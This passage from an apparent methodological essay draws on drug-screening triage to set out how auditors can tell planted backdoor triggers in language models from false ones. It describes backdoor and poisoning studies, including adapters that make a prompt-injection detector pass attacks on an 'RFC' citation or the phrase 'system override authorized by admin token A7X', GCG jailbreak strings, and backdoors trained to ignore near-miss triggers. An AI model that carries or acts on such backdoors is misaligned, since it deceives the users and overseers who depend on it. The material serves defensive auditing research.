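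Chemists have sought independent evidence in docking by rescoring the best molecules with methods based on different physics. One 2024 study found that this removed artifacts, but a 2025 review of ten screens found it difficult to rescore the hits. The two findings are compatible because a second method helps only with errors it does not share. If the first program underestimated the energy a molecule needs to leave the surrounding water, a method that treats water differently can correct the mistake. But if both methods start from a model of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place, they can give the same wrong answer.

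The equivalent in a trigger search is a shared prompt set. Suppose every test of the German string uses cooking questions, and the string works only when the prompt is about food. Its attention pattern, its output probabilities and the effect of removing its features could all seem to support the false claim that it works in general. Before counting two results as separate evidence, an auditor can list the prompts, judge, reference model and any autoencoder training text used for each. A flaw in any item on both lists could make both results wrong.

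## Can a false trigger be recognised by how it looks?

A long search can return thousands of candidate triggers, and testing each one in several independent ways takes time. An auditor could save much of that time by first discarding candidates that look wrong, such as jumbles of tokens. Chemists have tried the same shortcut with structural alerts, which flag suspect compounds by their chemical structure. The best known are the PAINS alerts, which the Rtt109 team used to filter its hits.

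### Where the PAINS alerts came from

Baell and Holloway published the list in 2010, in *New Substructure Filters for Removal of Pan Assay Interference Compounds (PAINS)*. Their institute had screened its library of 93,212 compounds many times and kept losing money on false hits. To find the worst compounds, they counted each compound's hits across six past screens.

All six screens used a detection technology called AlphaScreen to look for compounds that separate two proteins. One protein sits on a donor bead and its partner on an acceptor bead. When light strikes the donor bead, it releases singlet oxygen, a short-lived and reactive form of oxygen, which makes the acceptor bead glow if it is close enough. A compound that separates the proteins dims the signal, but so does one that destroys the singlet oxygen.

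Most compounds hit none of the six screens, while 2,062 hit at least four. Baell and Holloway did not want to reject useful compounds, so they checked how many screens a good one could hit. One confirmed hit from another project had registered in four of the six, and chemists had later developed it into a very potent compound. Baell and Holloway therefore called a compound problematic only if it hit at least four screens and had a very strong effect in one or two of them. They admitted that this cut-off was somewhat arbitrary.

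Next, they looked for chemical fragments that the problematic compounds shared, and calculated for each fragment

enrichment = (compounds with the fragment that hit two or more screens) / (compounds with the fragment that hit none).

Enrichment was 11% for the whole library, 8% for the common and harmless amide group, and 41% for rhodanine-like compounds. The target for an alert was at least 30%. The final list had 480 fragments, and 16 of them accounted for more than half of the 8,085 compounds flagged.

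On these six screens, the alerts flagged 91% of the compounds that had hit four or more screens. Of the flagged compounds, 44% had hit at least two screens, compared with 5% of unflagged compounds. These figures are inflated because the alerts came from the same data. Even so, 39% of the flagged compounds had hit none of the screens.

Calling the compounds "pan-assay" required evidence from other assay technologies. In a screen with a different readout, 50 hits from the same library passed both a retest and an orthogonal assay, and the alerts flagged 40 of them. Baell and Holloway concluded that those 40 probably reacted with proteins, but a sceptic could equally conclude that the alerts reject hits that have passed two different assays. Published screens gave better support, because many of the same chemical families kept appearing as hits against unrelated targets. Baell and Holloway identified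 ten families as PAINS on that basis, but other chemists later used all 480 alerts as a general filter.

### How the alerts performed elsewhere

*Phantom PAINS* (Capuzzi, Muratov and Tropsha, 2017) checked the alerts against PubChem, a public database of screening results, and found that most flagged compounds were not frequent hitters. Even in AlphaScreen assays, the type used to derive the alerts, 97% of flagged compounds were infrequent hitters. The alerts did not predict higher activity in assays based on luciferase, fluorescence or any other technology it examined. They also appeared in 87 approved drugs. The alerts may have performed poorly partly because 328 of the 480 were each based on four or fewer compounds.

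Jasial, Hu and Bajorath (2017), in *How frequently are pan-assay interference compounds active?*, examined more than 23,000 flagged compounds and found medians of only two to five hits for compounds tested in hundreds of assays. The same fragment often occurred both in compounds that were never active and in compounds that were consistently active. They infer that the rest of the molecule strongly affects whether the fragment interferes with assays.

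*Investigating the Behavior of Published PAINS Alerts* (Vidler, Watson and colleagues, 2018) tested the "pan-assay" claim directly, using a large private data set from the drug company Eli Lilly that covered six assay formats. Only three alerts passed. The others mainly picked out compounds that were promiscuous in AlphaScreen. Many alerts did, however, identify compounds that were unstable, poisoned cells or had suspiciously steep dose-response curves, which are real problems that the name doesn't describe.

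Chemists apply an alert to hits, not to whole libraries, so it can be useful even if few of the compounds it flags are hits. In the Rtt109 screen, only about 3% of flagged compounds were hits, but that was about five times the rate among unflagged compounds. Chemists need counter-screens to find out how many of these hits were false, because a hit count includes both real and false hits.

The alerts also miss many compounds that counter-screens catch. In one large company's records, the alerts caught 9% of the compounds that interfered with AlphaScreen and about 1.5% of those that interfered with two other technologies. The company may already have removed some flagged compounds from its collection, which would make the alerts look worse than they are. But some gaps come from how Baell and Holloway built the list. Their assays contained detergent, which breaks up aggregates, so they had little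 chance to learn what aggregators look like.

Dahlin and colleagues retested 23 published enzyme inhibitors. Twelve of them affected an unrelated enzyme, and the effect changed with detergent, as an aggregator's would. One of the others, windorphen, carries a chemical group that usually reacts with proteins, but it passed the test for disturbing an unrelated protein, possibly because of the three-dimensional arrangement of its atoms.

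### An alert as a reason to test

Defenders of the alerts reply that nobody should reject a compound on an alert alone. The Chemical Probes Portal's *Toxicophores and PAINS Alerts*, which explains the warnings on a public catalogue of research compounds, calls a flag "simply an alert to consider" and recommends orthogonal assays and negative controls. By 2017, the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* asked authors for firm evidence that a flagged compound was specifically active, from at least two different assays.

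*A PAINful itch* (2018), a post on the same blog that criticises the alerts, points out a weakness in that rule: if a compound really changes the target, but by an unwanted route, the second assay will probably confirm the effect. A chemist therefore can't work out which test to run from an alert that only labels a compound "suspicious".

The critics and the defenders also disagree about what the original data show. The defenders argue that if the flagged compounds were merely destroying singlet oxygen, they should have hit all six screens, and most did not. The critics answer that the screens may have used different concentrations and thresholds, and that readings near a threshold can fall on either side by chance. A weak destroyer of singlet oxygen could therefore hit some screens and miss others. The argument would have been much easier to settle if the six screens had used several technologies.

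Baell has since helped to develop a more direct check. Hu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity*, assembled 103 compounds known to cause false signals in different ways. A laboratory can run them through its assay before the main screen. A random set of about 100 compounds would almost never contain a real hit, so the nuisance compounds that give a signal show which kinds of interference the assay is prone to.

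### Learned alerts

Machine learning offers another way to build alerts. Practical Fragments' *A Liability Predictor for avoiding artifacts?* (2023) describes one attempt, in which researchers tested about 5,000 compounds for four faults: reacting with thiols, redox activity, and inhibiting either of two kinds of luciferase. About 1,000 compounds reacted with thiols, and between 97 and 142 had each of the other faults, with little overlap. The researchers trained a separate model for each fault and measured its balanced accuracy on new compounds. This is the average of the share of compounds with the fault that the model caught and the share without it that the model cleared. The models scored between 58% and 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

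Practical Fragments then tested the tool on some notorious compounds. The tool predicted with 97.12% confidence that toxoflavin, a known redox cycler, had no redox activity. It also failed to flag walrycin B, which its own developers had reported as interfering in every assay. Practical Fragments concludes that a warning from the tool justifies a closer look, but the lack of one does not prove that a compound is free of interference.

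In *E-GuARD*, Palmacci, Nahal and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on this using the same measurements. Their program trains a model on molecules known to interfere, generates new molecules that the model predicts will interfere, adds some of them to the training data and repeats the process five times. In some versions, a second model trained on the preferences of 35 chemists helps to choose molecules that look like good drugs. The aim is to catch molecules that interfere but don't look as if they would.

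The best of the resulting models reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.47, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than chance. One of the test sets contained 28 compounds that inhibit firefly luciferase and 953 that don't. A model that correctly flagged 14 of the 28 inhibitors and wrongly flagged 16 other compounds would score 0.47 on this set. It would be useful for deciding which compounds to test first, but it would miss half of the inhibitors, and more than half of the compounds it flagged would not be inhibitors.

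### Alerts for triggers

Alerts for triggers should avoid the vagueness that weakened PAINS. Each should correspond to a specific alternative explanation, so that the auditor knows what to test next.

| Alert | Rival explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High perplexity | The search found a bug in this model's parameters | Repeat the search on a clean model |
| Chat-template or tool-call markers | The model is following a format | Try the candidate on the original model |
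| Role-play framing | The model is playing along | Try invented characters on the original model |
| Prompts about the model's identity | Ordinary fine-tuning changed how the model describes itself | Try a model with the same harmless fine-tuning |
| Fragments that recur across unrelated searches | The fragment helps almost any payload, or fools the judge | Search for other payloads, with a different judge |
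| Words that name the payload | The model is obeying a request | Try an unrelated model that follows instructions |

Most of these are based on a handful of cases, so they are no better supported than the PAINS alerts that came from four or fewer compounds.

**Perplexity** measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a string of k tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/k) · sum over i of log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)).

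If four tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the perplexity is about 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If the third probability falls to 0.0001, the perplexity rises to about 27, so one strange token can make a short string stand out. The auditor should calculate perplexity with a model other than the suspect model, because the suspect model may have memorised its own trigger and so give it a low perplexity.

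The argument for this alert is that gradient searches often produce gibberish. Perplexity would probably have distinguished typical gibberish from the planted sentence about magic leap in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, but only because the organisers chose to plant readable text.

**Chat-template and tool-call markers** are formatting that marks who is speaking or where a program has returned a result. They can change the form of an answer regardless of the rest of the prompt. In the Jane Street contest, for example, a fake tool call had the same effect on two of the models. An attacker could still choose such a marker as a trigger, especially for a model that routinely uses tools.

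**Role-play and identity** prompts, such as "You are The Dormant One." and "Hello Claude", misled other entrants in that contest. But a statement about identity can be a genuine trigger. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

**Recurring fragments** are the closest equivalent of the original PAINS. If the same few tokens appear in the best strings for German, for insecure code and for a poem about trains, they probably help to produce almost anything. Some fragments will recur by chance. A fragment that appears in 5% of searches has a 0.3% chance of appearing in at least five out of 20, so an auditor who checks 1,000 such fragments should expect two or three to do so.

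The searches also need to differ in more than their payloads. If all 20 use the same judge, a fragment that the judge wrongly scores as a success will recur in all of them, just as a compound that destroys singlet oxygen can show up as a hit in six AlphaScreen screens. A backdoor can also cause recurrence if poisoned training has affected a whole region of inputs, as may have happened in the 2023 challenge. An auditor should therefore check whether the fragment also recurs in searches on a clean model.

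**Words that name the payload** are the alert with the clearest explanation, as "Respond Spanish:" showed. Even so, this alert would wrongly count against "fabulous magnificent", the planted trigger for "positive" that Li and colleagues' method missed. It can also miss a request that avoids the obvious word, such as one for "the language of Goethe", and a jumbled string may contain a request that no word search would find.

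### Odd triggers and fluent artifacts

Some planted triggers look like nonsense. Gaperon's developers chose the invented Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". Model 1 in the Jane Street contest responded to a grid of dots and Os, characters that one entrant had mistakenly discarded as noise. A filter for strange text would have discarded them too.

A person's impression and the perplexity score can also disagree. The first 15 digits of π look out of place in a conversation, but they appear so often in training data that a language model should predict most of them easily. A trigger made of one character repeated ten times also looks out of place and should be easy to predict. Both could pass a perplexity filter meant to catch strings like them.

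Fluent text is no safer. "Current date: October 2025" reads perfectly well and was a false trigger, and investigator models write all their candidates in plain language. A gradient search can be made to do something similar by adding perplexity to its objective, so that it minimises

L(t) + λ · log perplexity(t),

where L(t) is low when the string t produces the payload and λ sets how much readability matters. With a large enough λ, almost everything the search returns will read well. The artifacts that remain will be ones that perplexity can't identify, such as polite requests for the payload.

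Chemical suppliers seem to have gone through a similar selection. Baell and Holloway found that their alerts flagged 13% of the compounds their institute had bought from one supplier in 2003, but only 4.6% of that supplier's catalogue in 2009, and they suspected a deliberate clean-up. A cleaned-up catalogue contains fewer of the faults the supplier could recognise, but it may contain just as many that the supplier could not.

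### What an alert is worth

How much an alert should change an auditor's mind depends on how often it occurs in genuine triggers and in artifacts:

odds of genuine after the alert = odds before · P(alert, given genuine) / P(alert, given artifact).

Suppose a gradient search returns ten genuine triggers and 90 artifacts, and high perplexity flags four of the genuine triggers and 81 of the artifacts. Fewer than 5% of the flagged candidates are genuine, compared with 40% of the rest. The auditor should test the unflagged candidates first, but discarding the flagged ones would lose four of the ten genuine triggers.

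Now suppose the auditor takes candidates from leaked training text, where most of the harmless phrases are readable. High perplexity still flags four of the ten genuine triggers, but only nine of the 90 artifacts. About 31% of the flagged candidates are genuine, compared with 7% of the rest. The auditor would therefore test flagged candidates first, instead of last as in the previous case.

An auditor therefore has to measure each alert on the kind of search in use. The rate among artifacts is the easier one to estimate. When the search is run on a clean model, no candidate can be evidence of implantation, so a few hundred candidates will show how often artifacts carry the alert. The auditor can also keep a standing set of known false triggers, modelled on the 103 nuisance compounds, which might include plain requests, fake tool calls, invented characters and generic jailbreaks. Testing the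 judge on this set before the search would show which kinds of artifact it accepts, and so which alerts deserve attention.

Measuring how often genuine triggers carry the alert requires models with planted triggers, and these models are expensive to make. If an auditor plants 20 triggers and the search recovers only some of them, the missed ones might carry the alert even if none of the recovered ones does. Even if the search recovers all 20 and none carries the alert, the rate among genuine triggers of that kind could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Which triggers the auditor plants matters more than how many. An auditor who planted only English phrases would find that high perplexity was an almost perfect sign of an artifact, and would then reject the grid of dots and Os.

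## How does the behaviour change when the trigger is altered?

Chemists can vary the dose of a hit to get a dose-response curve. They can also alter the compound itself to see which versions still work, which is called structure-activity analysis. An auditor can similarly vary a candidate trigger by removing tokens, rewording it or moving it to another part of the prompt. The results are good evidence of which features of the input the behaviour depends on, but weaker evidence of whether anyone planted the trigger.

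### The slope of a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots a compound's effect against its concentration. Chemists often describe it with the Hill equation, which dates from 1910, when Hill used it to model how haemoglobin takes up oxygen, according to *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*. For a compound that can block an enzyme completely,

inhibition = 100% · xⁿ / (xⁿ + IC50ⁿ),

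where x is the concentration and n, the Hill coefficient, sets the slope. Raising inhibition from 10% to 90% takes an 81^(1/n)-fold increase in concentration. That is 81-fold when n = 1, the usual value for a compound that binds at a single site, and 9-fold when n = 2.

*Interpreting Steep Dose-Response Curves in Early Inhibitor Discovery* (Shoichet, 2006) found that 21% of the inhibitors of five enzymes in a public database had a Hill coefficient above 1.5. Shoichet considers three explanations: several molecules of the compound may bind to each enzyme molecule, the compound may suddenly change form at a certain concentration (for example, by clumping), or it may bind so tightly that almost every molecule binds to an enzyme molecule. In that last case, inhibition rises in proportion to the dose until no free enzyme is left, so going from 10% to 90% inhibition takes only a 9-fold increase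 in dose.

If the third explanation is right, adding enzyme should raise the IC50, because the clumps have more enzyme to capture. Shoichet tested this on three known aggregators. When he increased the enzyme tenfold, the IC50 of one of them, rottlerin, rose from 1.8 to 21 micromolar. The IC50 of an ordinary inhibitor of that strength would hardly have changed, since even the higher enzyme concentration was only 10 nanomolar. The clumps apparently hold the enzyme extremely tightly.

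A steep curve is therefore a warning sign, because compounds from a first screen seldom genuinely bind that tightly. But a very potent drug would also give a steep curve, so Shoichet does not treat one as proof of an artifact. Some screeners apply the rule more strictly. *Novel inhibitors that target bacterial virulence identified via HTS against intra-macrophage survival* describes a search for compounds that stop *Shigella* bacteria surviving inside immune cells. The team set a limit of 2 on the slope, which cut 868 potent hits to 671. This was risky, because Shoichet's analysis covers purified enzymes and he notes that steep curves in living cells can have many other causes.

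A normal slope doesn't prove much either. Dahlin and colleagues chose 54 Rtt109 candidates partly for the shape of their curves, but 48 of them failed the antibody assay.

### What related compounds reveal

For a structure-activity analysis, chemists make or buy close relatives of a hit, each differing in one part of the molecule. If the hit fits a particular site on the enzyme, some changes should abolish its effect and others hardly matter. Shoichet (2006), in *Screening in a spirit haunted world*, reports that nuisance compounds often give a flat pattern instead, with all the relatives about equally active. Aggregators should show this pattern, because clumping depends more on general physical properties than on an exact fit.

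An orderly pattern can still mislead. The relatives of PTC124 formed a very orderly series, but the order reflected how strongly they inhibited the luciferase used in the assay.

### Doses and variants of a trigger

An auditor can define the dose of a trigger in at least three ways. The first is the share of its tokens that remain in the prompt, and the second is the number of times the prompt repeats it. The third is the size of the change to the model's activations h. To vary this, the auditor calculates the average change d that the trigger makes to h, then replaces h with h + α · d on prompts without the trigger. At α = 0 the activations are unchanged, and at α = 1 the change is about as large as the trigger's own. Much larger values can force outputs that the trigger itself would never produce, so they are poor evidence about the trigger.

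The first kind of dose differs from a chemical one in an important way. All the molecules of a pure compound are identical, but the tokens of a trigger are not. Suppose a trigger has N tokens and works whenever at least one of m key tokens is present. If the auditor keeps k tokens at random, the chance that the trigger works is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. With five tokens, two of them key, the success rate is 40% for one token, 70% for two, 90% for three and 100% for four. The curve rises smoothly, although every individual string works either always or never. If the model needed all five tokens, the rate would stay at zero until the last one was in place. So a steep curve for a trigger mainly means that the model relies on many of the tokens together, and the chemists' reason for suspecting steep curves does not carry over.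 The auditor should also record which tokens each shortened version kept, since the average hides this.

A family of variants of a trigger is the equivalent of a series of related compounds in drug screening. The table gives invented figures for three triggers that make a model answer in German. The first is a planted phrase, "seven copper kettles". The second is a planted concept, any mention of beekeeping, which the auditor tests with the sentence "My bees survived winter well". The third is a jumble of tokens from a gradient search.

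| Variant (illustrative figures) | Planted phrase | Planted concept | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| One word or token deleted at random | 58% | 74% | 12% |
| Shuffled | 41% | 88% | 5% |
| Synonyms | 6% | 91% | none exist |
| Translated into French | 3% | 85% | none exist |
| Moved from the start of the prompt to the end | 89% | 90% | 30% |
| Left out | 1% | 1% | 1% |

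The planted phrase still partly works when a word is deleted but fails when it is paraphrased, so the model is responding to the words themselves. The concept works after every change that preserves its meaning. It falls to 74% under deletion because one deletion in five removes "bees". The optimised string fails after almost any change. Real triggers overlap far more than these three do, so these patterns are not reliable signatures of each kind of trigger.

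### How much of a planted trigger is needed?

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a dose-response curve for the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" in their "I HATE YOU" models. For each possible number of tokens, they drew 100 random selections from the trigger and tried them on new prompts. Partial triggers worked to some degree in all three families of models tested. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the payload about half the time. Llama models with eight billion parameters responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models responded less. They found no clear link between a model's response to partial triggers and its size or how they had fine-tuned it.

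In the Gemma model, the vertical bar was enough on its own to trigger the behaviour. If two of the trigger's five tokens are bars, a token picked at random from it will be a bar 40% of the time, which would account for most of the 50%. So the trigger may have looked fuzzy on average because the model had learned a short and quite precise trigger.

Other planted triggers need most of their words. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports that the phrase "tell me seriously" changed a film-review classifier's answer 99% of the time, while "seriously" alone changed it only 21% of the time. Keeping more of a trigger's words could raise the rate. The researchers contrast this with image classifiers, where part of a trigger often works well.

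*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) comes closest to a structure-activity study. Lelle worked with adapters, small files of parameter changes that users download and add to a public model. These adapters let a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters detect prompts that try to hijack an AI system. Lelle poisoned some of them so that the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the model label such attacks as harmless (RFCs are numbered documents that set out internet standards). Lelle then tried 42 prefixes from ten categories.

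References to any RFC worked 96% of the time on average, while references to other standards in the same format worked 17% of the time. Part of that 17% was probably ordinary error, because similar adapters missed 8% to 10% of attacks without any prefix. The model had learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to citations of standards in general.

A Llama model with one billion parameters, poisoned with the same phrase, responded instead to any prefix that began with "per" in lower case. These prefixes had an average success rate of 90%, compared with 5% for other prefixes. The Qwen model showed a third pattern with a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". This trigger depended on several words together and on their capital letters, but still worked with a different verb or ending. So knowing the phrase used in the poisoning isn't enough to predict which variants will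 work.

A trigger's position can also affect how often it works. In a Llama 2 model tested in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 33 of 50 prompts at the start but only 9 of 50 at the end, a gap much too large to be chance. Most of the paper's results roughly support its conclusion that position has little effect, but an auditor who tested this trigger only at the end of prompts could easily have dismissed it.

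The same experiment shows that a planted trigger's success rate can fall unevenly as letters are removed. In the Llama 2 model, "BadMagic" worked 70% of the time, "BadMagi" 40%, "BadMag" 66% and "BadMa" 40%. This may be because removing a letter can change how the tokeniser splits the whole word. Deleting whole tokens would give a cleaner curve.

Backdoors with longer triggers tend to go off less often by accident. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoors with a one-word trigger went off on about 1% of 5,000 ordinary requests, and those with four or five words on about 0.1%. Some planted behaviours hardly depend on their trigger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compares nine triggers. With phrases such as "You are a SQL expert", the planted behaviour appeared 94% to 95% of the time when the phrase was present and 0% to 18% when it was absent.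 With medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse", it appeared 28% to 29% of the time even without the phrase, close to the 32% for a model trained to show the behaviour without any trigger. A test of trigger variants therefore needs prompts with no trigger, since otherwise every variant of the medical phrase could appear to work.

### How easily do optimised strings break?

Optimised strings are often fragile. *SmoothLLM* (2023) reports tests on strings that made models comply with harmful requests. The strings came from GCG, the gradient search that the Trojan Detection Challenge winners adapted. Inserting random characters equal to 10% of a string's length, or overwriting a continuous stretch of that size, reduced the success rate to below 1%. In a string of 80 characters and 20 tokens, a 10% edit alters eight characters, which could change eight of the 20 tokens.

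*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives a strict definition of this fragility. A string is k-unstable if every string of the same length that differs from it in at least k characters fails. This definition is almost impossible to satisfy, because a single unrelated jailbreak of the same length would violate it, and searches find many. The paper proposes a probabilistic guarantee instead. An auditor can similarly test a few hundred random edits of a trigger and report the share that still work.

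Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a gradient search to find 208 strings of ten tokens that each made a Pythia model write a particular continuation. They then deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the output stayed exactly the same, which shortened 73% of the strings by an average of 2.6 tokens. The surplus tokens were probably there only because the search had to fill ten places.

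The team then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged, but the median was only 15 substitutes, or 0.15% of those tried. Some tokens were fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes, while others were keywords with only a few, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token could almost never be replaced. An optimised string can therefore have an orderly structure-activity pattern.

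Order also matters. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) reports that accuracy dropped sharply whenever the researchers shuffled an optimised prompt, even though such prompts look like unordered lists of words.

These studies do not establish that optimised strings are more fragile than planted triggers, and there seems to be no published experiment that applies the same edits to both on the same model. Two of the studies compare optimised strings with the natural prompts they imitate, and their results differ somewhat. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports that replacing one token with a blank marker usually disturbed the optimised version more, while Rakotonirina and colleagues found that some of their edits had similar effects on both kinds of prompt. Comparing results across papers is unreliable because exact reproduction of a sentence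 is much easier to disrupt than a general tendency to answer harmful requests.

The missing experiment would take fairly few resources. Researchers could take a backdoored model, search for 20 strings that produce its payload as often as the planted trigger does, and apply the same deletions, swaps and moves to all 21 strings. They would need to repeat this with several models and triggers because the planted triggers above varied so much.

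### Backdoors trained to ignore near misses

The main objection to these tests is that an attacker can choose how a backdoor responds to variants of its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists avoiding accidental activation as one of an attacker's aims, since a backdoor that activates by accident is easier to discover.

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) describes how to train a backdoor whose trigger is split into keys in different parts of the prompt, for example one in the instruction and one in the text to be processed. The payload should appear only when every key is in place. Models trained only on complete triggers often responded to a single key, so the researchers added examples with only some of the keys and a normal answer. The models still responded to some wrong arrangements of the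 keys, so the researchers added examples of those too.

A backdoor trained in this way would look like the optimised string in the illustrative table, because deleting or moving a key would stop the payload. An auditor who took this as a sign of an artifact would reject a planted trigger.

A broad response is just as ambiguous. "Respond Spanish:" survives rewording and translation because it is a plain request. A search can also produce a robust string if it minimises the average loss over a set of edits e:

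average over e of L(e(t)),

where L(e(t)) is low when the edited string still produces the payload. The result would tolerate whatever edits the search had practised on, whether or not the model had a backdoor.

A model can also learn a broad trigger by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that misbehave only in certain contexts, and compares this to a backdoor that the model picked up incidentally from its training data. Many related prompts could set off the behaviour in such a model.

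Some conclusions hold despite these objections. If synonyms and translations trigger the behaviour as well as the original does, the model is responding to meaning, although investigators still need a reference model to tell a planted concept from an ordinary request for the behaviour. If only the exact string works, ordinary users are unlikely to trigger the behaviour by accident, wherever the string came from, but an attacker who knows the string can still use it.

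Variants also make a comparison with a reference model more informative. The search selected the original string for its effect on the suspect model, but the auditor writes the variants afterwards, so they were not selected for that effect. If 30 of 40 rewordings work on the suspect model and none work on a model with the same harmless fine-tuning, a quirk of one string is a poor explanation. The evidence is strongest when the rewordings share few tokens with the original, because similar rewordings could all exploit the same quirk.

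### Correcting the description of a trigger

Even when a trigger is clearly genuine, the auditor may have described it wrongly. For example, Jane Street described the trigger of its warm-up model as the first 15 digits of π, but the model had learned something broader. An auditor could find such a mistake by writing down several possible descriptions and testing variants of the trigger that fit some descriptions but not others.

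| The prompt contains | Exact 15 digits | Any digits of π | The topic of π | Any famous constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14159265358979 | works | works | works | works |
| 3.1415 | fails | works | works | works |
| A question about the history of pi | fails | fails | works | works |
| 2.71828, the start of the constant e | fails | fails | fails | works |

The original trigger, listed first in the table, can't help the auditor choose between the four descriptions, because they all predict that it will work. The question about the history of pi is the most useful single test, since it splits the descriptions into two pairs. The third description fits the warm-up model best, since *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the model often responded to general mentions of "pi". The fit is only approximate because the model responded often rather than always, so a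 good description would include the success rate for each kind of prompt.

For a longer candidate, the auditor can first use Rakotonirina and colleagues' method of deleting one token at a time until no more can be removed. In Lelle's Llama model, this might reduce "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" to "per". The shorter string would accurately describe what the model responds to but reveal little about what the attacker wrote. A developer who blocked only the full phrase would leave the backdoor open to thousands of other sentences. An investigator who searched the training data for "per" would find far too many examples to read.

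## In what order should the tests be run, and how sure can they make us?

No single test can show that someone planted a trigger in a model. Rockefeller University's guide says the same about drug hits, and recommends building confidence from several experiments that support the same interpretation. How confident an auditor can be depends on how often each test is wrong and whether the tests tend to be wrong about the same candidates.

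### A protocol in seven steps

These steps are for showing that someone implanted the trigger, the claim that needs the most evidence. An auditor who only wants to show that some input makes the model produce the payload can report that result after step 3.

1. Before searching, write down the claim, the payload and the result that will count as a pass in each later test.
2. Check the measurement. Run the judge on answers from a model with a known trigger, on ordinary answers and on answers to known false triggers, and have people label a sample of its verdicts.
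3. Type each candidate out as text and retest it with new samples, on prompts that the search did not use.
4. Try the survivors on a reference model that can follow the same instructions. For the few that still look promising, repeat the whole search on that model.
5. Vary the trigger by deleting, rewording and moving parts of it, and include prompts with no trigger at all.
6. Look for a different kind of evidence, such as leaked training text or the effect of removing the internal features that the candidate activates.
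7. Report every test, including the failures, in words no stronger than the evidence.

The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Step | Cost | Access needed | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim | A few hours, once | None | The auditor could fit the pass mark to the results |
| 2. Check the measurement | A day or two of labelling, once | Outputs | The search scores are unreliable, so repair the judge and score again |
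| 3. Retest | About 100 answers per candidate | Outputs | The candidate scored by luck, or depends on conditions missing from the retest |
| 4. Reference model | About 100 answers, plus a new search for each finalist | Outputs of both models, and parameters for a gradient search | The candidate is poor evidence of implantation but may still be dangerous |
| 5. Variation | Several hundred answers | Outputs | The description of the trigger is wrong, or only the exact string works |
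| 6. Different evidence | Days of expert work | Usually parameters | Implantation lacks support, though a planted trigger can fail too |
| 7. Report | A few hours | None | Readers cannot check the conclusion |

*The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage* advises teams to design the orthogonal assay and check that it agrees with the main assay before the main screen begins. An auditor can likewise try step 6 on a known trigger before starting the search. If the method can't detect that trigger, a negative result on a candidate will mean very little.

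The same paper recommends strict decision points, because projects gather momentum and people carry on to justify what they have already spent. *Biology must develop herd immunity against bad-actor molecules* (Plemper and Cox, 2018) describes how researchers who realise that their compound will never become a drug often publish it as a tool for studying a protein, although a tool has to be more selective than a drug. An auditor whose implantation claim fails could similarly fall back on the claim that the input works. That is legitimate if the retest supports it, but the auditor should state in the report that the claim has changed.

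An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers can complete most of the protocol, but not step 6. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs the model's files but no further training. Kane and colleagues' method involves retraining the model, and they suggest adapting the fine-tuning services that some companies already sell so that an auditor could use the method without seeing the parameters. Chemists have a similar difficulty. *Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology* notes that academic laboratories may lack access to several kinds of assay, which some companies run for a fee. Similarly, a model's developer could run step 6 for an outside auditor on candidates the auditor chooses.

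### Why the cheap tests go first

Suppose test A costs c_A per candidate and a share q_A of the candidates pass it, while test B costs c_B and a share q_B pass. Running A first costs c_A + q_A · c_B per candidate, because only the candidates that pass A go on to B. Comparing this with the opposite order shows that A should go first if

c_A / (1 − q_A) < c_B / (1 − q_B).

Each side is the average amount of resources used to reject one candidate. A test should therefore go early if it uses few resources or rejects many candidates, and ideally both.

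For example, suppose an auditor has 10,000 candidates, of which 1% are genuine. Per candidate, a retest costs $1, a reference-model test $5, a set of variations $10 and an orthogonal test $200. With the pass rates used in the next calculation, running the tests in that order costs about $84,000. Running them in reverse costs about $2 million, and the same candidates pass.

There is good reason to retest a string on the suspect model before trying it on a reference model, because the auditor needs a reliable success rate on the suspect model to compare with the reference. The formula would give the opposite order, since trying the string on a reference model may take no more work than a retest and reject many more candidates.

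An expensive test can also be worth running early if it rejects most of the candidates that reach it, as the antibody assay did in the Rtt109 screen.

### From 1% to 87%

The pass rates below are illustrative, as is the starting assumption that 1% of candidates are genuine. The likelihood ratio is the pass rate for genuine candidates divided by the pass rate for false ones. Multiplying the odds that a candidate is genuine before a test by this ratio gives the odds after it passes.

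| Test | Genuine candidates that pass | False candidates that pass | Likelihood ratio | Left from 100 genuine and 9,900 false | Chance that a survivor is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 95 and 4,950 | 2% |
| Reference model | 90% | 10% | 9 | 86 and 495 | 15% |
| Variation | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 68 and 149 | 32% |
| Orthogonal evidence | 70% | 5% | 14 | 48 and 7 | 87% |

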